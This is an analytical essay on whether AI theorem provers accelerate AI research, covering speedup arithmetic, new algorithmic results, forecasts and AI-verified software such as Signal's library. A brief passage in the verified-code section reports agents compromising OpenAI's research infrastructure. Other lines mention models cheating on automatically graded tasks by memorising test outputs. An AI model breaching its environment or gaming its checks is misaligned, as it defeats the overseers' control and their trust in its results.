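Company data cover what outsiders cannot see, such as unreleased models and how staff spend their time. But the public depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases, according to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, and companies choose how to describe what they release. In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version of that document had a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. The public statement made the speedup sound smaller than it was, though a company selling shares might prefer to make it sound larger.

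The data also can't show how fast a company would have progressed without AI. That would require a comparable group of researchers to work without it for months, and no laboratory is likely to agree to that. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but the company had also bought much more compute, so it can't attribute the whole increase to agents.

### How much could proofs contribute?

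OpenAI sorted its agents' work into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Proof has no phase of its own and would presumably come under designing or analysing. In January, most of the agents' work was research and infrastructure code. By August, all the categories had grown, notably technical help and the monitoring of training runs. One would expect this mix of work in a field where people usually find out whether an idea works by trying it, and where progress has not required much new theory, as Patel (2026) observes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*.

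*Amdahl's law* gives the effect of speeding up one part of a job. It is named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who was writing about computers with many processors, but it applies to any work done in stages:

```
overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / k)
```

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that speeds up, and k is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose researchers spend 5 hours out of every 100 on proof-like work, and a prover makes that work 100 times faster. The 5 hours shrink to 3 minutes, so the whole job takes 95.05 hours and is about 5.2% faster. A prover that worked instantly would make it only about 5.3% faster, since 100/95 is about 1.053.

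A 5% gain in researchers' speed accelerates AI progress by less than 5%, because the experiments take as long as before. With L = 1.052 and s = 0.5, Cotra's formula gives an overall gain of 1.3%.

The 5% is only an illustration, since nobody seems to have measured the real share. To explain METR's estimate, the share would have to be much larger. Instant proofs alone would make researchers 4 times as fast only if proofs had taken up three-quarters of their time, and 9 times as fast only if proofs had taken up eight-ninths. Nothing in the accounts of OpenAI or Anthropic suggests that AI researchers ever spent that much time on proofs, so theorem proving can't be the main cause of a doubling.

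Proving ability could still become more important as other work gets faster. Suppose coding agents make the other 95 hours of work ten times faster but don't help with proofs. The job then takes 14.5 hours, and proofs make up 34% of it. A prover that is 100 times faster now cuts the total to 9.55 hours, a speedup of 52% instead of 5%. OpenAI says more generally that the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become bottlenecks. Proofs are unlikely to become one, though, because the general models that write the code can also write the proofs.

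Amdahl's law also assumes that people do the same work as before, only faster. If proofs took almost no effort, researchers might use them for checks they now skip, such as confirming that a change to a training program doesn't alter its results. Anthropic could help clarify this by publishing the proof-related entries among its 542 categories, with the hours spent on each.

### Could the new algorithms speed up training?

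Provers might also affect AI research through a single valuable discovery. Applying Amdahl's law to researchers' time would not account for this. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems found several famous results about how fast computers can solve problems. Training a large model takes an enormous amount of computing, so a faster method for the right operation could save a lot of it.

The right operation is probably matrix multiplication, which combines two tables of numbers. It takes up most of the computation in a transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses language models to rewrite programs repeatedly, keeping the ones that score best. In 2025, the company reported that AlphaEvolve had made one matrix-multiplication routine in Gemini's training 23% faster. This reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%, which by Amdahl's law means the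 routine had taken up about 5% of that time. AlphaEvolve found the improvement by running and timing programs, without a proof assistant.

The discovery that sounds most useful for training concerns the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies. Since the 1960s, computers have used a method called the fast Fourier transform, which takes about n log n steps for n numbers. OpenAI proved in November 2026 that about n√(log n) operations are enough, and that no method can do better in the standard model of such calculations, as Andreas Maier describes in *The FFT Is Not Optimal* (2026). If we ignore constant factors and take logarithms to base 2, the gain is √(log n):

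| Size of input, n | n log n | n√(log n) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 49,000 | 14,000 | 3.5 times |
| about 1 million | 21 million | 4.7 million | 4.5 times |
| about 1 billion | 32 billion | 5.9 billion | 5.5 times |

Constant factors could easily cancel this advantage. If the new method needs ten times as many operations as its formula gives, and the old one needs exactly the number its formula gives, the new method uses fewer operations only when √(log n) is greater than 10. This requires n to be above 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰ numbers, more than any computer could store. Moving data in and out of memory also often takes longer than the arithmetic in a Fourier transform, and reducing the number of operations does not necessarily reduce that movement.

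Even the full gain would hardly affect the training of an ordinary language model, because a standard transformer doesn't use Fourier transforms, although some experimental designs do. If a laboratory spent 1% of its training compute on them and got the whole 4.5-fold gain, training would become 0.8% faster. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a 0.8% gain equals about a day and a half of normal progress.

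Linear programming is further from training, since training a neural network is not a linear program. A linear program looks for the best value of a simple sum under a list of constraints, for example the cheapest way to supply several warehouses from several factories. OpenAI's new algorithm is *strongly polynomial*, meaning that the number of arithmetic steps depends on how many variables and constraints there are, but not on how many digits the numbers have. Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), counts this among the two big open problems in optimisation. But the new result is a guarantee about the worst case, and existing software already solves very large linear programs quickly. A laboratory might use linear programming to schedule jobs in its data centres, but this seldom holds up its research.

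OpenAI's AI disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, with a machine-checked proof that Lance Fortnow discusses in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic also posted an algorithm that one of its own models had found. The hypothesis was about 3-SAT, the problem of whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. It held that every method of solving 3-SAT needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. A method that refutes the hypothesis can still be too slow to use. One that took 2 to the power of n/log n steps, for instance, would need about 10³⁰ steps for 1,000 variables.

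However, some proofs that other problems are hard relied on a stronger version of the hypothesis, which is now also false. One of those problems is *attention*, the part of a transformer that compares every word with every other, so that doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. Josh Alman and Zhao Song had shown in *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (2023) that, if the stronger hypothesis held, no method could approximate attention much faster than this when the numbers involved were large. Their argument no longer rules out a faster method, but the refutation doesn't provide one, and a faster method may still be impossible for some other reason. Developers had also been using approximate shortcuts for attention long before the refutation.

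In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. But "algorithmic progress" here covers any improvement in how developers turn compute into capability, including better training data, network designs and reinforcement-learning tasks. Few of these improvements come from theorems about the number of steps a computation needs. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which fits a field that tests most of its ideas by experiment.

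Kaplan's claim raises the value of s in Cotra's formula. If nearly all earlier progress came from better methods, s is close to 1, and a 5% gain in researchers' speed adds about 2.6% to the overall pace of progress instead of 1.3%. That is still a small increase, and researchers would have to work about 4 times as fast to double the pace.

### Verified code and delegation

Proofs could matter more for checking AI's work than for making discoveries. Anthropic has found that human review has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If a proof showed that code met its specification, an engineer could review the specification, which is often much shorter, and skip most of the code.

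If a job takes an engineer 6 hours of writing and 2 hours of review, halving the review time cuts the total from 8 hours to 7, making the job 14% faster. If an agent then makes the writing eight times faster, the writing takes 45 minutes, and halving the review time cuts the total from 2¾ hours to 1¾, making the job 57% faster. Verification that shortens review therefore helps a laboratory much more if it already has good coding agents. This may be the most plausible way for provers to speed up AI research, but no laboratory seems to have published how much of its code it verifies or how much review time this saves.

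Some properties that matter to a laboratory are easy to specify. Engineers could prove that a program for dividing up training data uses every example exactly once, or that a language model can't see the words it is supposed to predict. Mistakes of this kind can be expensive because training often continues without an error message and produces a worse model. But there is no specification for "this experiment is a fair test of the idea" or "this new method will still work in a model a hundred times larger", which are the judgements researchers most need to trust an agent to make.

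Numerical code is also difficult to verify because computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of operations can change the answer. With the usual 64-bit numbers, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Fast training routines often rearrange sums, so a specification that required exactly the same output as the slow version would reject nearly all of them. Instead, somebody has to decide how large an error is acceptable and prove that the routine stays within it. Many engineers would rather skip the proof and compare the two versions on a million inputs.

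Verification could also let laboratories give agents more freedom. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service that ran its isolated training environments, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. The compute used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted. Proofs that such an environment blocks particular kinds of access might have prevented some of the damage. They might also let a laboratory restore an agent's access sooner, so a safety measure like this would speed up research too.

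The speedup might be smaller than the disruption suggests, because laboratories find other uses for idle chips. When OpenAI placed further restrictions on its Astra model in August, the compute used for Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59% in a week, but increased work on other models offset about 85% of the drop. Lifting the restrictions would presumably have moved most of that compute back to Astra without adding much to total compute use.

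### Proofs as training tasks

A laboratory might also value proof assistants as a source of material for reinforcement learning. This would speed up AI development without saving researchers any time, but it would depend on training spillover, for which there is little direct evidence. A laboratory that believed in spillover would need many hard problems that a computer can mark, and formal proofs have some advantages as a source of them.

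A proof assistant's kernel can check a formal proof without an answer key, even if the theorem was an open conjecture until the model proved it. Formal proofs also avoid a weakness of ordinary programming tasks, where a model can pass ten tests by memorising ten outputs. Memorising those outputs isn't enough to prove that a program works on every input. This advantage disappears if the specification is too weak, as in Max Tan's Dafny experiment.

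Instead of using formal proofs, laboratories can also write more tests or have one model grade another's informal proofs, which is less reliable than checking formal ones but works for subjects that Lean doesn't cover. So the benefit of formal proofs to a laboratory depends on how many other hard problems it can grade automatically, and on how often its models cheat on them. The companies have published far less about this than about how much their researchers spend on agents.

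## Forecasts: what progress in mathematics says about the pace of AI

The figures from AI laboratories aren't evidence that theorem proving is what speeds up their research. But AI improved at mathematics in 2026 much faster than most forecasters expected, and some people therefore expect powerful AI of every kind sooner. They are treating mathematics as a sign of how fast AI is progressing. The claim that building provers speeds up this progress is easy to confuse with that view, but it is about causes and needs different evidence.

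### Signs and causes

Progress in mathematics may predict the pace of AI without affecting it. Suppose a company trains a larger model every year, and each model is better than the last at proving theorems and at everything else, only because it is larger. Someone who saw only the proof scores could correctly predict that the company's models would soon write better software. If the company then removed every Lean proof from its training data, its models might prove fewer theorems, but their other abilities would improve on the same schedule.

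A sign can still justify a large change of opinion. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that AI methods in general are improving fast. If they are, AI has a 60% chance of solving some famous problem this year, and if they aren't, it has a 10% chance. When AI solves the problem, Bayes' rule gives the forecaster a new probability that methods are improving fast:

```
0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.72
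```

The kind of system that solved the problem also matters. If a specialised prover would have solved it whether or not general methods were improving fast, the forecaster has learned nothing about those methods and should stay at 30%. AlphaProof's silver medal in 2024 was closer to this case. The strongest provers of 2026 are general models, so success in mathematics is now better evidence about AI as a whole than it was in 2024.

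### Patel's argument from mathematics

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel treats progress in mathematics as a sign of what is coming in AI development. Early in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

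Patel's argument starts from *well-scoped* problems, which have a clear goal and a reliable way to tell whether it has been reached. AI now solves many such problems in mathematics. In September 2026, an OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Patel argues that this ability is worth more in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand things, and often care about a conjecture mainly because a proof might lead to new ideas. An AI laboratory mostly wants to know whether a new recipe makes training more efficient or models smarter, and will use one that works even if nobody can explain it.

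Patel's example is the transformer, published in 2017. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks it could have been invented two years earlier, since many people had already seen that attention could carry information across long sequences and make training easier to run in parallel. An AI system that could work nonstop and draw on the whole field's research might have combined these ideas sooner. This is plausible, but hindsight makes the invention look easier than it was, because in 2015 researchers would have had to pick attention out from many promising ideas.

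This argument uses mathematics only as a sign. It would be just as strong if no AI researcher had ever used a theorem prover.

### Ord's objection and Patel's answer

In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (August 2026), Ord places proof in the middle of a hierarchy of mathematical work. Machines took over numerical calculation in the twentieth century, then the manipulation of formulas, and are now taking over proof. The levels above proof are choosing which questions to ask and opening new fields, such as probability theory. Ord sees very little evidence that AI can do either.

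Choosing questions is hard because there are so many. Suppose a line of a mathematics paper has 60 characters drawn from 50 symbols. There are about 10¹⁰² possible lines, and if only one in a billion makes sense, that leaves 10⁹³ statements. A machine that settled a million statements a second until the last stars burned out, in perhaps 100 trillion years, would settle about 3 × 10²⁷. As Ord points out, even instantly judging whether a question is interesting wouldn't help, because there isn't time to look at them all. Mathematicians somehow find good questions without considering most of the bad ones. AI developers have no good benchmark for this skill, so they have no verifiable reward for training it.

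Ord also argues from information theory that posing a question can be most of the work. A yes-or-no question contains all the information in the final theorem except one bit, the answer. This shows how much goes into a question, but the number of bits in an answer doesn't measure how hard it is to find. Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859, and settling it took 167 years.

Patel accepts Ord's description of what AI can do but replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem anyway. If a system can get that far without asking deep questions, it might also get far in AI research, where laboratories care less about deep questions. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks proof is a minor skill, but it doesn't fully answer Ord, who compares finding a good mathematical question to finding a scientific hypothesis worth testing. AI researchers also have to choose which hypotheses to test,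 and each experiment uses computing power, whereas checking a failed proof usually takes very little. A laboratory with enough computing power for 50 large trial runs a month can test only 50 ideas, whether its agents propose 100 or 100,000. METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, which is a small piece of evidence for Ord's view.

An AI laboratory, however, doesn't have to choose from 10⁹³ possibilities, because it has existing methods, a list of known weaknesses and small models that let it test ideas with little compute. So Patel may be right that persistence makes up for much of what AI lacks in taste, though success in mathematics can't establish this.

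### Is AI research really like a mathematics problem?

Cindy Wu, replying to the essay on X, objected that before an AI can improve a score, somebody has to turn a vague goal into a measure the AI can't cheat on and find data that teach it the right thing. Wu considers this most of the work of building AGI and said Patel had skipped it.

Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that good measures already exist. (Recursive self-improvement means AI building better AI.) They include how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematics problems it solves, and whether a model trained only on material from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Patel adds that a real improvement in learning tends to show up on many measures at once. For example, researchers built the transformer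 for translation, and it was also good at generating images.

The measures vary in quality. Predicting unseen text is easy to score and has guided AI developers for years. Counting solved mathematics problems assumes that progress in mathematics tracks progress in general, which is partly what is in dispute. Even a good overall measure doesn't remove the difficulty Wu raises about particular abilities, such as judging whether a business plan is sound.

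Patel and a Princeton student, Jerry Han, compared public training datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that improvements in *pre-training* came more from better data than from better designs. Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The data had improved mainly because people filtered it better and generated more of it artificially. Patel thinks AI could take over this work because it is ordinary machine learning and needs no expertise in other subjects. The study covered only public datasets, and Wu's worry about cheating is most pressing at a later stage of training.

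Patel's reply also comes close to a causal claim. Developers first got reasoning models working in school mathematics and simple programming, and the same methods then proved useful elsewhere. In that sense mathematics helped AI progress, as a convenient place to try out methods. But this was mostly informal mathematics, so it is weak evidence about how much Lean or specialised provers contributed.

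### What a proof of the Riemann hypothesis implies about office work

Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos as 3Blue1Brown, correctly predicted that a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be one more benchmark for AI, with no sudden change when AI passed it. In *Grant Sanderson*, a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel recalls that Sanderson told him this three years earlier. Patel thought at the time that an AI able to win gold might be able to do anything a person can.

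Sanderson said in the later interview that the significance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem would depend on the solution. Some breakthroughs connect two existing fields. The number theorist Hugh Montgomery mentioned a formula related to the Riemann hypothesis to the physicist Freeman Dyson, who recognised it from work on the energy levels of atomic nuclei. A model trained on both literatures is well placed to find such a connection, but that skill has little to do with editing a video or running an office. Other breakthroughs need a whole new theory, and Sanderson would be surprised if an AI's ability to build one didn't spread to the rest of the economy.

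A test case came within months. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude and checked in Lean. He describes steering the work towards a combination of two quite different ideas that had succeeded in a simpler setting, after which Claude "far outpaced" its human partner. The proof develops an argument that Stepanov used for a related problem, and draws on a very large amount of existing mathematics. This sounds more like the kind of connection Sanderson described than a new theory, and a person chose both the problem and the starting point.

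It is too early to be sure how much we can infer about AI's general abilities from the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Harrison Dupré's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026) reports that the proof fills more than 250,000 pages. The Clay Mathematics Institute, in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), expects that getting from the formal proof to human understanding will be arduous. If mathematicians find a new theory in it, the proof will become stronger evidence about AI's general abilities.

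### Why forecasters who saw the same results disagree

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed two people who know about the year's progress in mathematics but disagree about the pace of AI. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects full automation around 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027.

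Erdil and Kokotajlo differ mainly over a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps improving AI even though the supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance of happening within three years, and Kokotajlo more than 50%. A simplified calculation shows why their estimates can be so far apart. Suppose AI makes improvements worth one year of normal progress, these make possible a further round worth r years, the next round is worth r², and so on. If r is 0.7, the rounds shrink and add up to 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3 years of progress. If r is 1.2, each round is bigger than the last, and progress accelerates until something else runs out. The value of r depends on how many improvements remain to be found and how much computing it takes to find them, and mathematicians' open problems provide almost no information about either.

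Kokotajlo's group shortened its forecasts in November for a different reason from Patel's. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) cite METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's progress in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, and all of them now expect AI to be able to replace a company's whole human research staff in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. The group's August model, described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), estimated when programming would be fully automated. Its inputs were METR's time horizons, the speedup of software engineers, and AI companies' revenue, none of which measures theorem proving.

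### How earlier forecasts turned out

In Sequoia Capital's 2024 interview *Why Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim of Harmonic Think AI Is About to Change Math*, Tenev, a co-founder of the company that makes the Aristotle prover, guessed that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2028 with human help or 2029 without it. He added that Navier–Stokes "might be 2026" and the Riemann hypothesis 2029. The notes to a later episode of the podcast Summation give the Harmonic founders' forecast for the first Millennium problem as 2027–2028.

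Researchers were far more cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, shows this by scoring 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own. Some of these forecasts concerned FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard problems whose answers a computer can check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the views of a panel of 277 experts on the Millennium problems. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* provides an exception to Todd's conclusion that almost everyone underestimated AI progress.

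| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a problem of Millennium Prize type in about 2054 (median) | 2026 |
| Tenev, 2024 | Riemann hypothesis in 2029 | November 2026 |
| Expert panel, August–September 2025 | 10% chance that AI solves or substantially helps solve a Millennium problem by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | 2026 |
| Todd | 7% chance of a Millennium problem by December 2027 | 2026 |
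| Todd, from August 2025 | FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Forecasters surveyed by Epoch AI | FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of 2025 (median) | 40.7% |

The panel's short-term forecasts are close to what one would get by ignoring AI's progress. People had solved one of the seven problems in 25 years, a rate of 4% a year. At that rate, the chance of another solution was about 9% by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030. Some of the more sceptical panellists cited this record. Others argued that the problems needed deep new concepts, or that the early dates were nearly impossible because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award.

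A single surprise doesn't show that a forecaster was careless, because events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. Several misses in the same direction are more worrying, but these forecasts aren't independent. If a new way of training models to reason works better than expected, all the cautious forecasts about mathematics fail together. The FrontierMath forecast for 2025 also shows that forecasters didn't always underestimate progress, at least about a year ahead.

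Todd gives two reasons his forecast was wrong. He doubted whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and he expected that producing new insights would be much harder for AI than solving hard problems with known answers. In mathematics, that difference in difficulty turned out to be small.

Tenev's dates held up well, but Harmonic didn't solve either problem. The solutions came from OpenAI and from Anthropic's work with Claude, and both companies mainly build general AI. A forecaster can be nearly right about when something will happen but wrong about who will do it or how.

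### Mathematics and ordinary work

Todd and most other forecasters were more accurate about the economy than about mathematics. They expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had expected mathematics to come first. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a survey from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of forecasting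 geopolitical events.

The headline date of 2050 is earlier than it would be without the assumption. Experts give AGI a 50% chance by then if the assumption holds, but the assumption itself has only an 80% chance of holding. That makes the overall chance 40% by 2050, so it reaches 50% somewhat later. Experts put the 75% mark at 2065, which suggests a date between 2050 and 2065.

In the 2025 survey, a straight line between the panel's figures for 2030 and 2040 reaches 50% for a Millennium problem in about 2037, roughly 13 years before the panel's 2050 date for general office work. The Millennium problem milestone was reached in 2026. Someone who trusts the 13-year gap should now expect AGI around 2039, close to Erdil's date. But the 2050 date could reasonably stand if mathematics was a special case because a computer can check the answers. The survey doesn't settle which view is right, and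 it closed before most of the year's famous results.

The wording of the AGI question also matters, because people are predicting what a panel will agree on, which is slightly different from what will be true. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which launched the panel, describe an error in how the institute had presented the answers to a similar question, and the institute revised its report.

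### A forecast about provers themselves

None of these forecasts isolates the effect of building provers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* comes closest, since it asked the panel how the growing use of AI would affect AI research. But that question covers every use of AI, including coding agents and data filtering, so a large predicted effect would be compatible with provers contributing nothing.

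Isolating the effect would require a conditional question, such as the example in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) of how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. But even the answer to a conditional question can reflect correlation rather than causation. A sensible forecaster would raise their estimate of the chance of AGI by 2030 if AI proved a particular famous conjecture in 2027, because the proof would be evidence that AI was improving fast.

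It would be better to ask forecasters how many months sooner AGI would arrive if a donor who knew nothing about recent progress gave $1 billion to specialised provers in January 2027. Because of the donor's ignorance, the gift would not be evidence about AI progress, so any change in the forecast must reflect what the money does. For comparison, forecasters could also estimate the effect of giving the same sum to general work on reasoning.

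Alexander reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, so asking them would be cheap, but it is still unclear whether they can handle conditional questions. Nobody could fully score the conditional forecasts, because the donor either gives the money or doesn't, and only the outcome of that choice can be observed.

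## Evidence from defence: software that AI-written proofs have secured

Alex Ray's case for theorem provers depended almost entirely on security. For years nobody could test it, because few organisations could afford to prove anything about ordinary software. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind announced, within three weeks of each other, AI-written proofs about code already in use, including the encryption library that the messaging app Signal uses.

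### What a verified program used to cost

The verification of seL4, a small operating-system core, took 20 person-years and about 23 lines of proof per line of code. Other projects took less work. For example, the proofs for CompCert, which translates C programs into machine code, are eight times as long as the translator, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

Larger programs should cost far more. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay for people who fund computer security, combines three findings from the small amount of data available. Effort grows in proportion to the length of the proof. The length of the proof grows with the square of the length of the specification, and specifications for parts of seL4 grew roughly in line with the code. Together these imply that effort grows with the square of the length of the code:

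```
effort = P · (n / L)²
```

Here P is the effort it took to verify a reference program of L lines, and n is the number of lines in the new program. The seL4 team thinks it could repeat its proof in 8 person-years. Linux has about 40 million lines, 4,000 times as many as seL4, so verifying it would take 8 × 4,000², or 128 million person-years.

Because proof effort grows with the square of a program's length, making proofs 100 times easier with AI lets the same amount of work cover a program only 10 times as long. The essay's upper limit on the effort anyone might put in is 7,500 person-years, a 2008 estimate of the work that went into Linux. That would be enough to verify a program of very roughly 100,000 lines without AI, or a million with a hundredfold speedup.

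This calculation uses the cost of a single project, as the author acknowledges. It also assumes that longer programs need longer specifications. That is true when proving that a program does everything it should, but "this program never crashes" is one sentence however long the program is. Anthropic's project used specifications of this kind.

### Turning a fuzz test into a theorem

A *fuzz test* feeds a program enormous numbers of random or malformed inputs and watches for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests continuously on more than a thousand open-source projects. Here is a simplified fuzz test for cJSON, a small C library that reads JSON, a common format for exchanging data:

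```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    cJSON *json = cJSON_ParseWithLength((const char *)data, size);
    cJSON_Delete(json);
    return 0;
}
```

The test passes whatever bytes it receives to cJSON, then frees the memory and stops. It checks only for crashes, so it doesn't compare cJSON's output with a correct answer.

Such a test is already most of a specification. Somebody has chosen a part of the library that strangers' data can reach, and has written code that calls it properly. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the company describes how it worked with Theorem, a formal-methods company, to turn tests of this kind into theorems. The theorem covers every input below a size limit:

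```
for every input d smaller than 64 MB,
every run of the test program on d exits normally
```

"Exits normally" rules out crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). A memory-safety error is a read or write outside the memory the program has set aside, and an assertion is a check that programmers write into their code.

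The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits. A fuzzer that tries a million inputs a second tests about 3 × 10¹³ in a year. Good fuzzers narrow the search by keeping any input that reaches a new part of the program and making variations on it. But if a bug appears only when eight particular bytes have one exact value, and the fuzzer gets no feedback that it is getting close, trying every value at that rate would take about 585,000 years.

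Reusing fuzz tests also partly answers the forum member's objection to Ray that better provers wouldn't help people decide what to prove, because programmers had already decided this for crashes.

### How a failed proof exposes a bug

Claude then tried to prove each theorem in Rocq. An invented example shows how a failed attempt can lead to a bug:

```c
char name[64];
if (len <= 64) {
    memcpy(name, input, len);
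    name[len] = 0;
}
```

This code copies `len` bytes into the array `name` and writes a zero after them to mark the end. The array has 64 places, numbered 0 to 63. To show that the last write is safe, a prover needs `len < 64`, but the program only ensures that `len <= 64`. The proof fails when `len = 64` because the program then writes the zero just past the end of the array. Attackers can sometimes use a mistake like this to take over a program.

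Changing `<=` to `<` fixes the bug. Claude can then finish the proof and submit it to Rocq's kernel. People still need to review the repair, since a patch that made the program reject every name would also satisfy the theorem.

A failed proof doesn't always mean the program has a bug, because the prover may not be good enough to verify a correct program. Anthropic's published material includes specifications for programs that Claude could not verify, so others can try to find out whether those programs have bugs.

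According to Anthropic, Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Google had been fuzzing these libraries, so the bugs are good evidence that the project added something to random testing. They are weaker evidence that formal proof helped, since Claude is also good at finding bugs by reading code. Testing whether proof helped would require a second copy of Claude to look for the same bugs, with the same budget, without trying to prove anything.

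### 180 million lines of proof

Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* that Claude proved the no-crash property for 239 entry points (places where a fuzz test calls into a library) in 123 libraries in a few weeks. The proofs total 180 million lines, or about 750,000 per entry point.

cJSON gives a sense of how long these proofs are. Its main source file has roughly 3,000 lines. At seL4's ratio of 23 to 1, a proof about it would take 69,000 lines. A proof of the average length in Anthropic's project would be about 250 times as long as cJSON, and would establish much less than the seL4 proof did. cJSON is smaller than most libraries, so a proof for it should be shorter than the average, but the contrast with seL4 is probably real.

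One reason is that Claude worked on compiled code, the instructions a processor carries out. In C, the last write in the example is `name[len] = 0`. In machine code, a prover must track which register holds `len`, work out the address the processor will write to, and show that nothing in between has changed either. The theorem also covers any code from C's standard library that the program runs. In return, nobody has to trust the compiler, which could introduce a bug into a correct program.

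The length hardly matters until a proof needs repair, but then no person will be able to navigate 750,000 machine-written lines.

The theorems describe a simplified computer that runs a single-threaded program, complete in one file, on Linux with a fixed amount of memory and a RISC-V processor. As Anthropic acknowledges, most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, with a different version of C's standard library. The proofs therefore don't strictly apply to an ordinary laptop, but they are still good evidence about how the libraries behave on one, because a mistake in the C source would usually show up on every processor.

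The 239 entry points average about two per library, and a library may offer hundreds of functions. The theorem does not cover memory errors in functions that no fuzz test calls. Where Claude had to patch a library first, the theorem applies to the patched version, so users benefit only if the library's maintainers accept the patch.

### Signal's encryption, down to the machine code

A messaging app that sent every message unencrypted could still satisfy Anthropic's specification, because the specification only rules out crashes. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes Google DeepMind's attempt to prove that Signal's code keeps messages secret.

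Two phones that use Signal first agree on a secret key, through a handshake called PQXDH, and then keep replacing it by a method called the Triple Ratchet. To see what replacing keys achieves, suppose that a phone computes each key from the one before, using a function H that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse:

```
k₂ = H(k₁)     k₃ = H(k₂)     k₄ = H(k₃)
```

If the phones delete each key after using it, a thief who steals k₃ can't work back to k₁ or k₂, so earlier messages stay secret, a property called *forward secrecy*. But the thief can compute k₄ and every key after it. To prevent this, the phones regularly agree on a new random secret s and compute k₄ = H(k₃, s). A thief who has k₃ but not s can't compute k₄ or read later messages. Cryptographers call this recovery *post-compromise security*.

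DeepMind's agents proved both properties for libsignal, the reference implementation of Signal's protocol. They also proved the secrecy of the handshake and *authentication*, meaning that nobody can pose as one of the two people. Cryptographers had already proved similar properties of the protocol's design, but those proofs don't rule out errors in the code, such as failing to delete k₁. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe their proofs as the first to connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used cryptographic protocol.

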